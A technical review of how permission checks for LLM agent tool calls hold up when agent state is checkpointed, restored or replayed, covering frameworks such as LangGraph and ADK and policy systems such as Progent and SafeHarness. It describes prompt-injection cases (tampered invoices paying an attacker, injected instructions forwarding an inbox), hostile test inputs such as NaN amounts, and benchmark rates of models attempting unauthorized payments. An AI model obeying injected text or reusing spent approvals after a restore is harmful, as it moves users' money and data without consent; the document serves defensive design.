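# Least-privilege enforcement for LLM agent tool use under state rollback and replay

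## Tool calls, permission checks and checkpoints

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by asking other software to take actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending money. A permission system decides which requests go through. Its designers usually assume that the agent's history only moves forward, so that a used approval stays used and a payment stays in the agent's memory. But agent products now let a user save the state of a run, return to it later and have the agent continue from there. Returning to a saved state doesn't reverse payments or recall sent emails. Least-privilege enforcement under rollback and replay means keeping the permission system correct when a user restores a saved state.

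### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a person by calling tools in a loop. In each pass, ordinary software called the agent framework sends the model a text containing the user's task, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model's continuation of this text may include a tool call, which is a request with a tool name and arguments, such as "send payment" with the recipient Bob and the amount 500. The framework extracts the call, runs the matching program, appends the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool call. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in one sentence for a summary of what recent emails say about an event, saved to a text file,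 and the agent searches the emails, retrieves them and writes to the disk.

The model never accesses the mailbox or the bank itself. It produces text, and ordinary code holds the complete request before anything happens. The model also keeps no memory from one pass to the next. It has only the conversation that the framework sends, so if the framework leaves out the line that records a payment, the model has no record of that payment when it produces its next output.

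### Least privilege and the policy check

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles for secure systems, two of which matter most here. Least privilege, which should also govern what an agent can do, gives every program and every user only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation requires the system to check authority at every access to every object, even if the program passed an earlier check.

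For an agent, the natural time for that check is after the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs. A policy check is trusted code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. It has to be outside because a model's behaviour is probabilistic, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets through 1%, which an attacker can look for. The model also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, which can contain instructions that steer its next call.

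Least privilege depends on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's purpose isn't known until the user types an instruction. Policy languages are used to turn that instruction into rules.

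Checking whether an agent may read issue 745 gives the same result every time, but checking whether it may pay someone depends on how many times it has already done so. Here, an approval is a decision by a person or an authority that allows a stated action a stated number of times, and that number is the approval's budget. To enforce the budget, the system must record each use of the approval where the next policy check can find it. If the record is durable and stored outside anything the agent's software can roll back, it is an authorization ledger. Many systems instead store the record with the rest of the agent's state.

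### Saving a run and going back to it

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some of the agent's state. A restore, also called a rollback or a rewind in products, replaces the current version of that state with the saved copy.

From there the run can continue in two ways. Re-execution runs the agent forward again, with new model outputs and new tool calls. Replay from the record returns the stored result of an earlier tool call without carrying out the call again. Confusingly, LangGraph, a widely used framework from the company LangChain that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes, uses "replay" to mean re-execution. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that nodes after the checkpoint run again, and that model calls and requests to outside services "fire again and may return different results". Restate, a recovery engine with a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK),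 does replay from the record. It writes every model call and tool execution to a journal, so that an agent that crashes can pick up where it stopped.

A fork is a new, separately labelled branch that continues from a checkpoint. In LangGraph, a developer can create a fork by editing the state at an old checkpoint. LangGraph then creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original history intact. LangChain notes that resuming a past execution always adds a fork to the history, even without an edit.

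Crash recovery is the oldest reason for saving checkpoints. A process that crashes hours into a run should lose minutes of work at most. Checkpoints also allow human correction. LangGraph can pause at a node, show a person the state, and continue once they answer or approve. It needs a checkpoint to do this because the person may take days to respond. People also go back to an earlier checkpoint when the agent has done something they didn't want. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) cites a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent action. Some users also want to try two approaches from the same starting point.

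The ability to restore an earlier state also changes how much people check beforehand. *Checkpoints*, from the makers of Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, recommends automatically approving file edits and commands, letting the agent work, and restoring if the result is bad. According to Cline, with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is a fair description of a bad file edit, but a command can also publish a package or call a payment service, and restoring a snapshot of project files undoes neither.

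### Three recovery boundaries

The important thing to find out about any product is therefore its recovery boundary, which separates the state that a restore reverts from the state it leaves unchanged. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and sorted them into three groups by the main kind of state that a restore brings back: the framework's records, the files in the workspace, or the whole machine the agent works on.

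**Framework state.** LangGraph saves a checkpoint at the end of every "super-step", in which all the nodes scheduled for that step run. Each checkpoint contains the graph's accumulated state, such as messages and intermediate results, and the names of the nodes due to run next. A graph with two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Checkpoints don't include files, the state of remote services, or anything the application puts in a "store", which LangChain provides for data that should outlive a single conversation thread.

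The saved history may also have gaps. According to the JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers*, even the most durable of three settings lets the next step begin before the previous checkpoint has reached storage, so a crash can lose recent checkpoints. If the crash happens before the first write, the thread looks the same as one that was never started. LangChain advises developers who need to tell the two apart to record the start of the job somewhere else before running the graph. Likewise, a missing checkpoint doesn't prove that a payment wasn't made.

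Google's ADK can rewind a session to the point just before a user request. If a user has made requests A, B and C, the developer names B to undo B and C and return to the state after A. *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that a rewind restores state and stored files that belong to the session, but not those that belong to the user or the whole application. If a tool has changed an external system, the developer is responsible for putting that system right. The undone requests stay in the log for auditing, but ADK leaves them out of the text it prepares for the model. The documentation also advises against rewinding an active session, because ADK doesn't write the state, files and log in a single atomic transaction.

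**Workspace files.** Coding agents mostly save project files, but they do so at different times. Cline takes a snapshot after each tool use and stores it in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. (Git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code.) The snapshot includes files that the project's Git doesn't track. The user can restore the files, the conversation, or both. Wu and colleagues observe that such tools don't cover running processes, installed software or files elsewhere on the machine.

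Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a checkpoint at each user prompt and offers a similar choice of restoring code, conversation or both. It covers less of the disk because it tracks only the edits the agent makes with its own file-editing tools. If the agent changes a file with a shell command, a rewind leaves the change in place. A rewind also leaves in place most edits by subagents, the helper agents that handle parts of a task. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the last one.

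Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, has checkpoints that are off by default. When a user turns them on, it takes a snapshot just before it writes a file or runs a terminal command that it recognises as destructive. It takes at most one snapshot per directory in each turn of the conversation, and none when its terminal runs inside a container. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes begins a restore by saving the current state, so that the user can reverse the restore. It then restores the files it changed itself, skipping any that the user has edited since, which it detects by comparing each file with a fingerprint of what it last wrote. Finally, it removes the last turn of the conversation to bring the model's context into line with the files. Because it removes only one turn, a restore that goes back several turns leaves the conversation with turns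 later than the restored files.

**The whole sandbox.** E2B rents out isolated cloud machines, called sandboxes, in which agents run code. The developer's program triggers each snapshot, which saves the filesystem and memory, including running processes. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its open network connections. A developer can start any number of new sandboxes from one snapshot, each with the same files and memory contents, including any password or counter a program held when the snapshot was taken. E2B can also save only the disk, in which case a new sandbox boots afresh. The sandbox is the widest of the three boundaries, but it excludes remote services. It also excludes the conversation if the agent's loop runs on the developer's own server and only sends commands to the sandbox.

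Replit, an online platform for building applications, doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. Its checkpoints include files, conversation, configuration and the contents of the database, but a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, users have to tick an option when rolling back to include the development database, and the production database has a separate restore procedure.

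Wu and colleagues put the general situation into a small model. Let K be the set of components that a checkpoint covers. A restore at time t produces a configuration with three parts:

- for every component in K, the state that the checkpoint recorded;
- for every component outside K, some recovered state ρ, which may be its present state, an older one, or one that the software rebuilds from another source;
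- the outside world W, as it stands at time t.

In the model, K, ρ and W can come from different moments. When a Cline user restores only files, K is the set of project files, ρ is the current conversation, and W holds everything the agent has pushed, posted or paid since the checkpoint. Making K larger shrinks ρ but does not change W.

### Why a second run differs from the first

Re-execution after a restore generally doesn't reproduce the first run exactly, which makes restores harder to reason about. Wu and colleagues represent each event in a run as a pair consisting of an operation and the chance factors that determine its outcome. A restored checkpoint holds the state before the event but doesn't fix those factors for the second attempt.

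Sampling is the most familiar of them. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. Token i has probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is its score and T is a setting called temperature. A second draw can pick a different token, which changes the text that the model uses to generate all later tokens.

Even at temperature 0, when the software always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles several users' requests in one batch may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two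 tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which one the software picks.

Tool results can also change between runs. A bank balance, a search result or a colleague's calendar may be different an hour later, and the model's next call depends on what the tool returns. A person whom LangGraph asks again may also reply differently. The second run may therefore reach the same payment by another route, request it with a different note to the recipient, or never request it. A permission checker can't rely on exact text to recognise a repeated call.

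### The output commit problem

Rolling back a system does not undo what it has already sent to the outside world, a difficulty computer scientists met decades ago in systems of several machines that exchange messages and recover from crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has handed out. Before such a system sends any output, it must make sure that no later failure can lose the state from which the output was sent, a requirement known as the output commit problem. The simplest solution is to write every nondeterministic event to durable storage before anything that depends on it becomes visible, which is safe but slow. In 1985 Strom and Yemini proposed a faster one, optimistic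 recovery. Messages inside the system flow without waiting for the log, but under the rule in the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message leaving the system must wait until the log contains every earlier message that led to it. After a crash, the machines replay the logged events in their original order and return to a state consistent with the output already sent.

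This solution is harder to apply to agents for two reasons. First, it assumes that the system can identify and log every nondeterministic event, which Elnozahy and colleagues call the piecewise deterministic assumption. For an agent, those events include each model output and each tool result. Restate's journal does roughly this kind of logging, while LangGraph's time travel runs the later nodes again instead. Second, the classical protocols try to bring a crashed system forward to the latest state they can recover, but a user who presses "restore" often wants a state from before the output. Even a perfect log doesn't prevent the user from choosing one.

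An external effect is a lasting change outside the recovery boundary, such as a payment or a sent email. Preventing or offsetting an unwanted effect also requires action outside that boundary. A payment service may accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it carry out a repeated request only once. A compensation, such as a refund, is a new action that offsets an earlier effect.

### A payment of $500 to Bob

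Suppose a user tells an agent to settle a bill. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a tool call that pays Bob $500. The policy requires a person's approval for payments, so the policy check holds the call and the framework asks the user. The user approves one payment of $500 to Bob. This approval fixes the action, recipient and amount, and has a budget of one payment. The framework adds the approval to the agent's state and saves a checkpoint just afterward.

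The effect of a restore depends on where the checkpoint is. In LangGraph, the example might have one node that asks the user for approval and a second that pays Bob. Restoring to a point before the first node runs it again, so the user is asked again. The checkpoint in the example comes after that node. LangChain illustrates this case with a form that asks for a name and then an age. If a developer forks between the two questions, LangGraph keeps the name and asks only for the age. Similarly, the checkpoint here contains the user's yes, and the payment node runs next. At this point, Bob has received nothing and the approval is unused.

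## Writing and enforcing a least-privilege policy for tool calls

When the agent in the $500 example calls its payment tool, the policy check has to allow the approved payment to Bob and block every other payment. To do that, it needs rules to compare the call against. Someone has to write those rules, and someone has to decide whether they can change once the agent has started reading invoices and emails.

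### Tools, arguments and default denial

A least-privilege policy starts with a list of the tools the agent needs. An agent that settles bills has to read invoices and send payments. It doesn't need to send email or edit the company's list of payees, and if the developer never connects those tools, nothing the model writes can run them. The list is easy to make and removes a lot of risk, but it's too coarse to allow a $500 payment to Bob and block a $50,000 payment to a stranger, because both are calls to the same tool.

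The rules therefore have to cover arguments as well. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a policy language that does this. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, look inside an array or match text against a pattern. In slightly simplified notation, a policy for Bob's bill might be:

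```
allow  read_invoice  when { id = "INV-88" }
allow  send_payment  when { to = "acct_bob" and amount = 500 and currency = "usd" }
forbid send_payment  when { 500 < amount }, fallback: ask the user
```

Progent checks each call against the rules for that tool, forbid rules before allow rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Suppose the agent calls `send_payment` with Bob's account, 500 and "usd". The forbid rule doesn't apply because the amount isn't above 500, and the call meets every condition of the allow rule, so the payment goes ahead. Now suppose someone has tampered with the invoice and the agent calls the tool with the account "acct_eve" and the same amount. Neither payment rule applies, so Progent blocks the call by default. Whoever wrote the policy didn't have to know about Eve. If the default were to allow, they would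 have had to list every account except Bob's.

Small omissions in a rule can change what it allows. Without the condition on currency, the policy would allow 500 of any currency. The rule identifies the recipient by account, not as "Bob", because a contact list can hold two Bobs. It doesn't restrict the note to the recipient, which is convenient because the agent can word it freely, but the agent could also put something private in it.

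When Progent refuses a tool call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model as if it were the tool's result. The default message includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. In Shi and colleagues' running example, an injected instruction gets the agent to try to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the email, and after receiving the error message, the agent posts the summary the user had asked for.

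### What three frameworks check by default

Developers who build on a popular framework don't get argument rules unless they add them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, of LlamaIndex (another agent framework), and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three control which tools the model can use, but by default none has code that checks a call's actual argument values against a policy before the tool runs and blocks the call if the check fails.

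LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result and raises no security alert. In the Stripe toolkit, a developer can list the permitted actions and use an API key with limited rights. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. Checking the form of the arguments doesn't help, since an attacker's account number is as well formed as the intended recipient's. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority can steer how it uses that authority.

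To show this in working code, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change in a mock backend. The demonstration shows how the framework handles such a call, but because the output was fixed, it doesn't measure how often a model would write one. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models for that rate. The 12 cheap models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

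The audit covers only particular versions and doesn't include Stripe's own servers, and its author, Mellafe Zuvic, is an independent researcher who also offers a tool to fill the gap. But anyone can check the finding about defaults by reading short stretches of public code. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the findings vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave this check to developers, who can add it. LangChain, for instance, has middleware that requests a person's approval before a tool runs.

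ScopeGate checks each tool call in a fixed order. The tool must be on the operator's list, each restricted argument must have one of the listed values, and any amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. If the tool has side effects and the policy requires an idempotency key, trusted code must have supplied the key. ScopeGate denies any call that fails a check or causes an error.

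The money test has that odd form because of a bug in an earlier version, which denied a call if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN ("not a number"), a special value for an undefined number, is false, so a call with NaN as the amount went through. Mellafe Zuvic found this with a suite of 48 hostile inputs, which also included look-alike letters, invisible characters and misspelled tool names. After the fix, ScopeGate denied all 48. In another test, an attacking model saw the reason for each denial and tried again, for 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded. This is some reassurance about error messages like Progent's, which also tell an attacker why a call failed, but 40 rounds against one attacker isn't many.

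### Who writes the rules

Many developers write security rules for their coding agents, such as "never touch the production database", in instruction files that the agents read from the project folder. This is the wrong place for them, because an instruction file can advise the model but can't enforce a rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. The rules may also be lost during a long conversation, because agents shorten it by summarizing. In another study cited in the paper, the summaries kept on average 17% of the constraints the user had set.

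The two designs differ on who may write a policy that sits outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no model write any part of the policy, even in a draft before the run. The list of permitted accounts must come from data that the operator controls and must not change during the conversation. The reasoning is that injected text that corrupts a model's call can also corrupt any permissions the model writes for itself.

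Shi and colleagues let a language model write most of the policy, because an agent's task changes with every request and writing a new policy by hand each time is impractical. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then drafts rules for that task. It does this before seeing any emails or web pages, and Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so an attacker can't influence the draft. The draft can still be too broad if the request is vague.

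People can add what Progent calls generic policies, which stay fixed across tasks. An organization might use one to forbid payments abroad, for instance. Progent applies the generic policy first and turns to the task policy only if no generic rule covers the call. A task policy therefore can't allow a call that the generic policy explicitly forbids, but it can allow one that the generic policy alone would have blocked by default for lack of a rule. An organization therefore needs a forbid rule for anything it wants to rule out. The algorithm doesn't match the formula Shi and colleagues give for the guarantee, under which the combined policy never allows more than the generic policy alone.

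For payments, Mellafe Zuvic's position seems safer. The list of accounts a company pays is short and changes slowly, and someone already maintains it. The position is much harder to apply to a request like "do what Alice's email says", where nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it has read the email.

### Letting the policy change during a run

Shi and colleagues use that request as their example. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The email is a to-do list that includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, the workplace chat service. The policy must then expand to let the agent read other emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow messages to that name only.

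Bob's bill raises the same problem. Before the agent opens the invoice, the policy can allow `read_invoice` but can't name a payee. The payment rule can only be added later, in response to an invoice that a stranger may have written.

Progent uses two model prompts to update its policy. In the first, the model judges whether the latest tool call could require a policy change. This prompt includes the call but not its result, so injected text in the result can't influence the answer. If the answer is yes, a second prompt includes the result, and the model proposes a new policy. Injected text can influence this proposal, so Progent never accepts it without comparing it logically with the current policy.

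Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing new. Otherwise it is an expansion. The sets can be infinite, so Progent can't compare them call by call. Instead it turns each policy into a formula. For a given tool, let Φ_P(v) be true when the argument values v satisfy the conditions of at least one allow rule and of no forbid rule. The proposal is a narrowing if, for every tool,

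∀v: Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v).

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that reasons about numbers, text and logical conditions, and it can determine whether a proposed policy expands the old one. It looks for a set of arguments that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If one exists, the proposal is an expansion.

Suppose the current rule allows a payment to Bob when the amount equals 500, and the model proposes "at most 500" instead. This is an expansion because the new rule allows a payment of 499 and the old one didn't. Going from "at most 500" to "exactly 500" is a narrowing. Replacing Bob's account with Alice's counts as an expansion because it adds a permission, even though it also removes one.

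Progent applies narrowings at once. Expansions go to an approver, which the user can set to accept everything, refuse everything, accept for certain tools, or ask a person. Between two approved expansions, the policies form a shrinking sequence:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Under what Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement, the agent gains no permission until the approver agrees, even if an attacker completely controls what the model proposes.

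*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, arguing that despite the two prompts, the defence depends on the model to filter out malicious instructions, and an update could accidentally loosen the policy. With the solver in place, that objection applies if the approver accepts everything. If the approver is a person, the weak point becomes that person, who has to notice that the account number in a proposed rule isn't Bob's.

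### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and the attacks are instructions planted in the text that their tools return. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios and five styles of attack. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before.

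In those runs, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every expansion, to represent the worst case of a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore made no difference to the result. The 1.0% shows that GPT-4o writes decent policies and that a deterministic check enforces them, but it doesn't measure monotonic confinement.

When the first policy was frozen for the whole run, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time, so most of the protection comes from rules written before the agent reads anything untrusted. Fewer attacks succeeded when the approver refused all expansions than when it accepted them all. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though this assumed a careful user who would refuse a payment rule that didn't restrict the recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a user wouldn't see many requests.

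One of the defences compared with Progent uses a model to select the tools a task needs and removes the rest. It doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so it has to allow all payments or none. It did worse than Progent on both security and completed tasks.

Shi and colleagues' results exclude two AgentDojo attacks that persuade a travel agent to prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because no rule about permitted calls can stop an attack that stays within the task. On ASB, most failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the real tools. Adding some human knowledge to the rules eliminated the failures. The main model dates from August 2024, and later models resist injected text better even without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. Attacks on the policy updater itself,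 such as text telling it to allow all tools, raised the success rate only marginally.

Developers can install Progent as a library or as a proxy. The library runs inside the agent's program and takes a few lines of code to add. The proxy runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools. It requires no change to the agent, but calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy, so it can't block them.

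### Risk tiers, tokens and the origin of an argument

Progent decides whether to allow a call based on the tool and its arguments, while other systems use different criteria. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into five risk tiers: reading, writing, executing code, using the network and destroying data. At the start of a session, SafeHarness issues a cryptographically signed token for each available tool, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. It allows a call only if the token hasn't expired and has uses left, and the tool's tier is at or below the current ceiling. SafeHarness also signs each tool's description when the developer registers it. If someone later edits an email tool's description to say that every message must be copied to an outside address, the signature no longer matches and SafeHarness blocks the call.

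These tokens specify a tool but not a payee, so a `send_payment` token with one use left would cover a payment to Eve as well as to Bob. SafeHarness uses a separate layer to distinguish such payments, which scores each call's risk by fixed rules. It approves calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a second language model to judge, so the decision on a payment with an intermediate score is again probabilistic.

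Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, with simulated tools and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. In the simplest set-up, with the model's reasoning mode off, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 51% to 29%, and the rate of successful attacks from 49% to 26%. Another language model judged which behaviour was unsafe. These results aren't comparable with Progent's much stronger ones, because Agent-SafetyBench includes many tasks that the agent should refuse outright because the request itself is dangerous. The figures also cover all of SafeHarness's layers together, so they don't show how much the tokens contribute.

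SEAgent borrows mandatory access control from operating systems, where an administrator sets rules that programs can't relax, even for data they own. According to Shah and Kathrotia, SEAgent applies such rules to a graph of how information flows between agents and tools. It blocked attempts to gain extra privileges, including cases where one agent used another as a confused deputy.

The same call can be safe or dangerous depending on where its arguments came from. If the user typed Bob's account number, the agent can use it. If the number came from an emailed invoice, someone should check it first, even though the tool call looks identical. PACT, a 2026 design, uses this kind of provenance for each argument. FIDES, which Shah and Kathrotia describe, attaches trust and secrecy labels to messages, arguments and tool outputs, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Labels help only if they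 are preserved, and agents that condense their notes into long-term memory often keep a claim but drop the limits its source put on its use. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

AIRGuard, another 2026 design, checks authority when the agent acts. If a user approves a plan and later changes part of the instruction, any permission that came from the old wording should lapse. Shah and Kathrotia cite work that records which permissions depend on which part of the instruction, so that the software can withdraw only the affected permissions.

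### Decisions that depend on history

Suppose the agent pays Bob and then calls `send_payment` again with the same account, amount and currency. The small policy allows the second call because the same rule matches its arguments. The user approved one payment, but Progent's conditions can't express "once" because they can refer only to constants and the current call's arguments. A later update could remove the rule, and Progent would automatically accept that as a narrowing. But the updating model would have to propose the removal, and Shi and colleagues list sending an email among the actions after which no update is needed. A payment may well fall into the same group.

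A decision is history-free if it depends only on the call and a fixed policy. Most argument rules are history-free. So is ScopeGate's money ceiling, which means ten payments of $500 all pass a ceiling of $500. Enforcing a limit L on total spending requires tracking the sum s already spent and allowing a new amount a only if s + a ≤ L. Enforcing an approval with a budget of b uses requires tracking the number of uses so far, u. The check allows the call if u < b and then adds one to u. For a one-time approval, b is 1.

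Trust labels also depend on history, since a label records where a value has been. A narrowed policy depends on history too, though less obviously. Progent checks each call only against the current list of rules, but that list results from everything the agent has read and the user has approved up to then.

Restoring saved state doesn't make an expired token valid again, as long as the expiry check reads the time from a clock outside that state.

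These checks can only be as reliable as the records they use. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, researchers ran logs of past agent runs through a monitor that could enforce rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. It raised an alarm on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

The three systems whose mechanisms are clearest on this point keep different kinds of history.

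| System | What its decisions use from the past | Where that is | What its authors state about a restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The current policy, after all updates and approvals | In the agent's program (library mode) or in the proxy | Nothing |
| ScopeGate | Nothing of its own; it requires an idempotency key for some calls | With the service that receives the key | Nothing; the policy stays fixed for the whole conversation |
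| SafeHarness | Uses left on each token, the tier ceiling, recent violations | In the software around the model | A rollback lowers the tier ceiling; token counts aren't among the listed contents of a checkpoint |

A fixed policy like ScopeGate's treats the same call the same way before and after a restore, unless the restore replaces the policy file. The history-dependent decisions rely on the run only moving forward. Between approved expansions in Progent, each policy allows no more than the one before it, so an earlier policy allows at least as much as the current one. Shi and colleagues' algorithm never returns to an earlier policy, and they don't discuss a run that does. Whether a narrowing survives a restore would depend on where the developer keeps the current policy. In library mode, a restore that reloads the agent's whole program could bring back an old policy, while a proxy on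 another machine would keep the latest one.

SafeHarness has its own rollback, so Lin and colleagues did consider part of the problem. When the system attributes a call to an injected instruction, it restores the last checkpoint and lowers the agent's permission ceiling by one tier. The first step disables destructive tools, and the second also disables network tools. The ceiling rises again after a run of safe actions, for example five. A payment tool would presumably count as a network tool, though, so it would still be available after a single rollback.

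It is less clear whether a rollback restores a token's spent uses. The number of uses left has to be stored somewhere, because a token's signature only proves who issued it. Lin and colleagues say a checkpoint contains the file system, the length of the execution history and the agent's protected memory. In their pseudocode, SafeHarness issues tokens once, at the start of the session, and the rollback acts on the environment. This suggests that a used token stays used, but they don't say so.

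## What goes wrong with permissions after a restore

In the $500 example, the framework saved a checkpoint just after the user approved one payment to Bob. Suppose the model then writes the payment call and makes up a transaction reference, "pay-7f3a". The policy check allows the call, and the payment service moves $500 to Bob's account. Then the agent's process crashes before the framework saves the next checkpoint.

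The operator restarts the run from the last checkpoint. The restored state contains the user's approval, a count of zero uses, and no record of a payment. The payment step runs again, and the model writes a call with the same account and amount but a new reference, "pay-c21e". The policy check allows the call because the count of zero is below the budget of one. The payment service has no earlier transaction with that reference, so it processes the request as a new payment, and Bob has $1,000.

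| Moment | Uses of the approval in the agent's state | Total paid to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0 | $0 |
| Just before the crash | 1, in memory only | $500 |
| After the restore | 0 | $500 |
| After the second payment | 1 | $1,000 |

Nobody attacked the agent, and apart from the crash, all the software worked as intended. The mistake is also hard to find afterwards, because the agent's state shows only one approval, used once. An auditor has to compare that state with the bank's records to discover the other $500.

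Frameworks advise developers to make external calls safe to retry. This works well in an ordinary program because a retry sends the same request, and the service can recognise it by its reference. A re-executed agent writes a new request, possibly with a new reference, so the service may not recognise it as a retry. The agent might check Bob's recent transactions before paying, but it may not do so every time, and a pending payment may not be listed yet.

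### Repeated actions and revived approvals

The double payment combines two failures that can also occur separately. In action replay, a restored agent repeats an action because the restore erased its record of it. In authority resurrection, a restore brings back a permission the agent had already used up.

Suppose a user approves one payment of up to $500 to any supplier on the company's list, and the agent pays Bob $500. A restore then brings back the used approval. The agent reads the invoices again, starts with a different one, and pays Carol $300. Even a payment service that catches every duplicate would let both payments through, because they are different payments. The agent has made two payments when the user approved only one, which is authority resurrection without action replay. The reverse can happen to an agent with standing permission to send payment reminders. It needs no approval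 for each reminder, so a restore has no used approval to bring back, but the agent may still send a customer the same reminder twice.

A proof-of-concept experiment in 2026 tested both failures with Claude Code, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and simulated services. The agent produced a duplicate in 10 of 10 runs with a restore and in 0 of 10 without one. The runs without a restore make it unlikely that the agent simply tends to pay twice. With so few runs, the true rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 100% with a restore and from 0% to about 31% without one. Because the experiment used only one model and services built for the test, it shows that a restore can cause duplicates but not how often this happens to companies that use agents.

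For authority resurrection, the experiment compared two ways of validating an approval. A stateless validator, which checks that an approval is genuine but keeps no list of those it has already accepted, accepted a used approval again in 2 of 2 attempts. A stateful validator, which keeps such a list, refused every time. Two attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but the result follows from the design, because a validator with no record of earlier uses can't distinguish the second use of an unexpired approval from the first.

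### What the framework reports show

A survey of 12 agent frameworks, conducted alongside the experiment, cites documentation and issue reports as signs that maintainers already know about the problem. Some of these sources support the claim better than others. The ADK documentation is one of the better sources. It explains that a rewind leaves external systems unchanged while the model "effectively forgets" the undone requests, which creates the conditions for action replay. However, it describes a hazard rather than a reported incident.

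The security advisory *OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk webhook replay could trigger duplicate inbound processing* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a different problem, which can occur without restoring a checkpoint. OpenClaw is an agent that can receive messages from the chat service Nextcloud Talk through webhooks, which are requests that one service sends to notify another of an event. OpenClaw checked the signature on each webhook but kept no durable record of the ones it had processed. Someone who had captured a genuine request could send it again after a time window expired or OpenClaw restarted, and OpenClaw would process it again. The flaw resembles stateless validation because the signature proved that a request was genuine but not that it was new. The developers fixed it by adding a persistent record of webhook events, which OpenClaw checks before acting on a message.

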